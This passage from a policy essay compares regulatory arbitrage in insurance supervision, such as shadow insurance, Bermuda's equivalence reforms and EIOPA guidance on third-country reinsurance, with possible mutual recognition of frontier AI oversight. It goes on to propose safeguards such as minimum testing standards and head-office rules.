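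These cases fit the first table in one respect, because a supervisor whose insurers sell mostly abroad has less to lose at home. The cases do not show that Liechtenstein, Denmark or Ireland relaxed their rules to attract insurers. All three applied the same EU law, so any weakness was in how they supervised insurers.

CBL Insurance Europe's sister firm in New Zealand, CBL Insurance, was a major reinsurer of both it and Alpha, and its collapse in early 2018 brought down both companies. The EU had never found New Zealand's regime equivalent, but the European companies could still count CBL Insurance's reinsurance because it had a good credit rating, which it kept until shortly before it failed. An independent review later found that New Zealand's supervisor should have been more sceptical and acted sooner.

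### What EIOPA asked supervisors to do

EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on supervision of reinsurance concluded with third country insurance* (April 2024) sets out how national supervisors should treat this kind of dependence. It draws on real cases from national supervisors without naming them, and it mainly concerns reinsurers from countries without an equivalence decision. Such reinsurers provided 16.76 percent of the reinsurance that European insurers were counting on in 2021, according to EIOPA's impact assessment, while those from equivalent countries provided 18.39 percent. Most of the non-equivalent share came from the UK and the United States, but €3.6 billion came from Barbados and €1.3 billion from Micronesia.

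EIOPA wants supervisors to talk to an insurer before it signs a large contract and to ask why it chose a foreign reinsurer. The insurer should study the law of the reinsurer's country, including whether an administrator there could cancel the contract or keep the collateral if the reinsurer failed. The reinsurer must have a sufficient credit rating, but the insurer should not rely on the rating alone. If the risks are still high, the insurer can spread the business among more reinsurers or hold collateral in its own country.

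These checks would probably have helped with CBL, whose rating gave little warning. EIOPA responded by asking the host's insurers and supervisors to do more of the checking, without banning reinsurance from non-equivalent countries. It also applied a few of the same expectations to reinsurers from equivalent countries. For instance, an insurer that depends heavily on one Bermudian company should still examine that company in detail.

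### Bermuda's stricter laws

The clearest evidence that recognition can raise standards is Bermuda's laws of July 2015, which included the head-office rule and met most of EIOPA's objections. Insurance Journal's *Bermuda Adopts Solvency II ‘Equivalency’ Measures for ‘Open Insurance Markets’* shows the motive by reproducing an industry bulletin that presents the changes as a step towards full equivalence.

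Bermuda's main insurance associations supported these laws. Its commercial insurers wanted stricter rules because the EU would not otherwise recognise them, whereas firms in the two-country example want lax rules because the host accepts those rules anyway. The bulletin comes from an insurers' association, so it is not independent, but an association has little reason to invent its support for a law that binds its own members. The EU had this influence because it decided only after Bermuda had passed the laws.

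The cases differ in how far they depended on a decision to recognise another regime.

| Case | Role of recognition | Effect on standards |
|---|---|---|
| American shadow insurance, 2002–12 | No equivalence decision | Insurers moved policies to companies with less capital |
| American life business in Bermuda | American recognition since 2020 removed a collateral duty, but the movement began earlier | Disputed; Bermuda has since tightened its rules |
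| American life business in the Cayman Islands | Apparently none | Differences in rules may be a motive; American regulators plan tighter standards |
| Gable, Alpha and CBL Insurance Europe | Automatic recognition under EU law, with no assessment of each supervisor | Common rules, but supervision failed to protect customers abroad |
| Bermuda's 2015 reforms | EU equivalence decision | Bermuda tightened its rules to qualify |

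Business has moved to jurisdictions with lighter rules mostly where the host did not carefully assess the other supervisor. This favours selective over automatic recognition. The comparison is not controlled, though, because both countries with full EU recognition had strong reasons to want it.

### AI developers and the choice of jurisdiction

No government formally recognises another's oversight of frontier AI, so no developer can yet have moved to exploit such recognition. There is some evidence on whether developers avoid strict jurisdictions at all.

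Developers have delayed products in Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, months after its launch in the United States and the UK, because the Irish data protection authority had raised questions. Meta paused its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024 and introduced a limited version in March 2025. Its licences for some Llama models that process images also exclude companies and individuals based in the EU. These decisions mostly concerned privacy law and uncertainty about regulation in general, not safety tests for frontier models. The companies also stayed where they were and gave up some European business for a time, instead of relocating to keep access to the market.

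Threats to leave are much weaker evidence. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 opponents of a California AI safety bill warned that it would drive developers out of the state, and the governor vetoed the bill. California passed a milder law in 2025, and no leading developer appears to have moved its head office because of it. However, that law lets developers write most of their own commitments, and a stricter one might have led some to move.

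Governments seem to worry about losing AI companies. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed their AI bill partly because they feared it would make the UK less attractive to developers. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, and a year later the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The companies' request may have contributed to the postponement, but the technical standards for those duties were also late. The EU kept its powers over frontier models.

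American states have both weakened and strengthened their frontier AI rules. New York cut the maximum penalties in its frontier AI law by 90 percent before the law took effect, as part of changes that brought it closer to California's. Illinois started from a similar model and added compulsory outside audits, which it would have had no reason to do if states were simply competing to be the most lenient. But neither New York nor Illinois is home to many frontier developers, so they have less to lose from strict rules than California does.

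The AI proposal closest to a market in supervisors concerns private bodies, not countries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government license several private organisations to certify AI developers. A developer could choose one of them and would receive protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants the organisations to compete on cost and method, but recognises that this could start a race to the bottom. The government would therefore audit each organisation regularly and could revoke its licence if, for example, it ignored a developer's failures. A reckless or deceitful developer would lose its protection from lawsuits.

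These safeguards depend on one government with authority over all the competing supervisors, and no government has that authority across countries. The EU could stop relying on a foreign supervisor, but it could not close that supervisor down or stop other countries from accepting its work.

### Are models easier to move than insurers?

A developer can copy a model to a data centre abroad within hours. Moving the company is much harder, because frontier developers need specialised staff, enormous computing power and a government that will let them export their models. But the company may not have to move. In shadow insurance, insurance groups kept their staff and customers in place and moved only the liabilities, by signing contracts with affiliates.

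A developer might do something similar if the EU recognised any developer under the supervision of country X. A company in San Francisco could open a small subsidiary in X, give it the legal right to release the model in Europe and ask X's authority to approve it. The engineers, the weights and the dangerous experiments would remain in California, where X's authority has no power to inspect them. This arrangement is hypothetical and would achieve little under current law, but recognition could make it useful to developers.

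The saving in fees and paperwork would probably be too small to tempt a large developer, but a faster decision might be worth much more. Suppose a new model earns €500 million a month and a full set of tests costs €5 million. Approval one month sooner would be worth 100 times as much to the developer as free testing. Countries competing for AI companies would therefore probably compete on speed. A host should watch for shorter tests at least as closely as for changes in the law.

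The United States has little need to join a race to lower standards, since most of the leading developers are already there. Smaller countries with cheap electricity and few developers would gain more from offering quick approval, but a host country would lose little by refusing to recognise their oversight.

### Safeguards that would carry over

Several insurance safeguards could be adapted to AI, though no government seems to have proposed adapting them in this way. The most basic is a minimum standard for supervision. A host country could agree to recognise another country's testing only if testers had a set number of weeks with each model, tested it with its safeguards both on and off, and could recommend a delay. Countries trying to attract developers could then compete on the quality of their staff or the clarity of their procedures, but not by cutting testing time below the minimum.

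A host could also copy Bermuda's head-office rule and ask where a developer really does its work. It would recognise an authority's oversight of a developer only if that authority could inspect the developer's senior managers, main research staff and model weights. The San Francisco company's subsidiary in country X would fail this test. A large developer with laboratories in several countries would be harder to assess, and the host might have to require a college of supervisors before relying on any of its members.

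Insurance supervisors increasingly compare what a company must hold before and after it moves business abroad. The IAIS says this is useful because one regime may require larger reserves and another more capital, so only the total is informative. For AI, the host could compare the safeguards the old and new authorities would require for the same model. If the new authority required less, the host would run its own tests until it understood why. Bermuda's approval process suggests a further step, in which the new authority would agree not to take on a developer if the old authority raised serious concerns.

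American regulators also examine reinsured business themselves. A recent guideline, AG 55, requires life insurers to test whether the assets behind large reinsurance deals are adequate, and it can apply even when the reinsurer is in a recognised country. The AI Office could similarly retest models at random to detect careless foreign tests.

Finally, a host could exclude some models from recognition, as the EU did with captive insurers. It might exclude models with dangerous biological capabilities, or any model whose developer had changed its home authority in the past year. Each exclusion would make a race to lower standards less rewarding, because a developer that moved would still face the host's own tests for the models that matter most. But each would also reduce the savings from recognition, so a host with few testers would have to choose its exclusions carefully.
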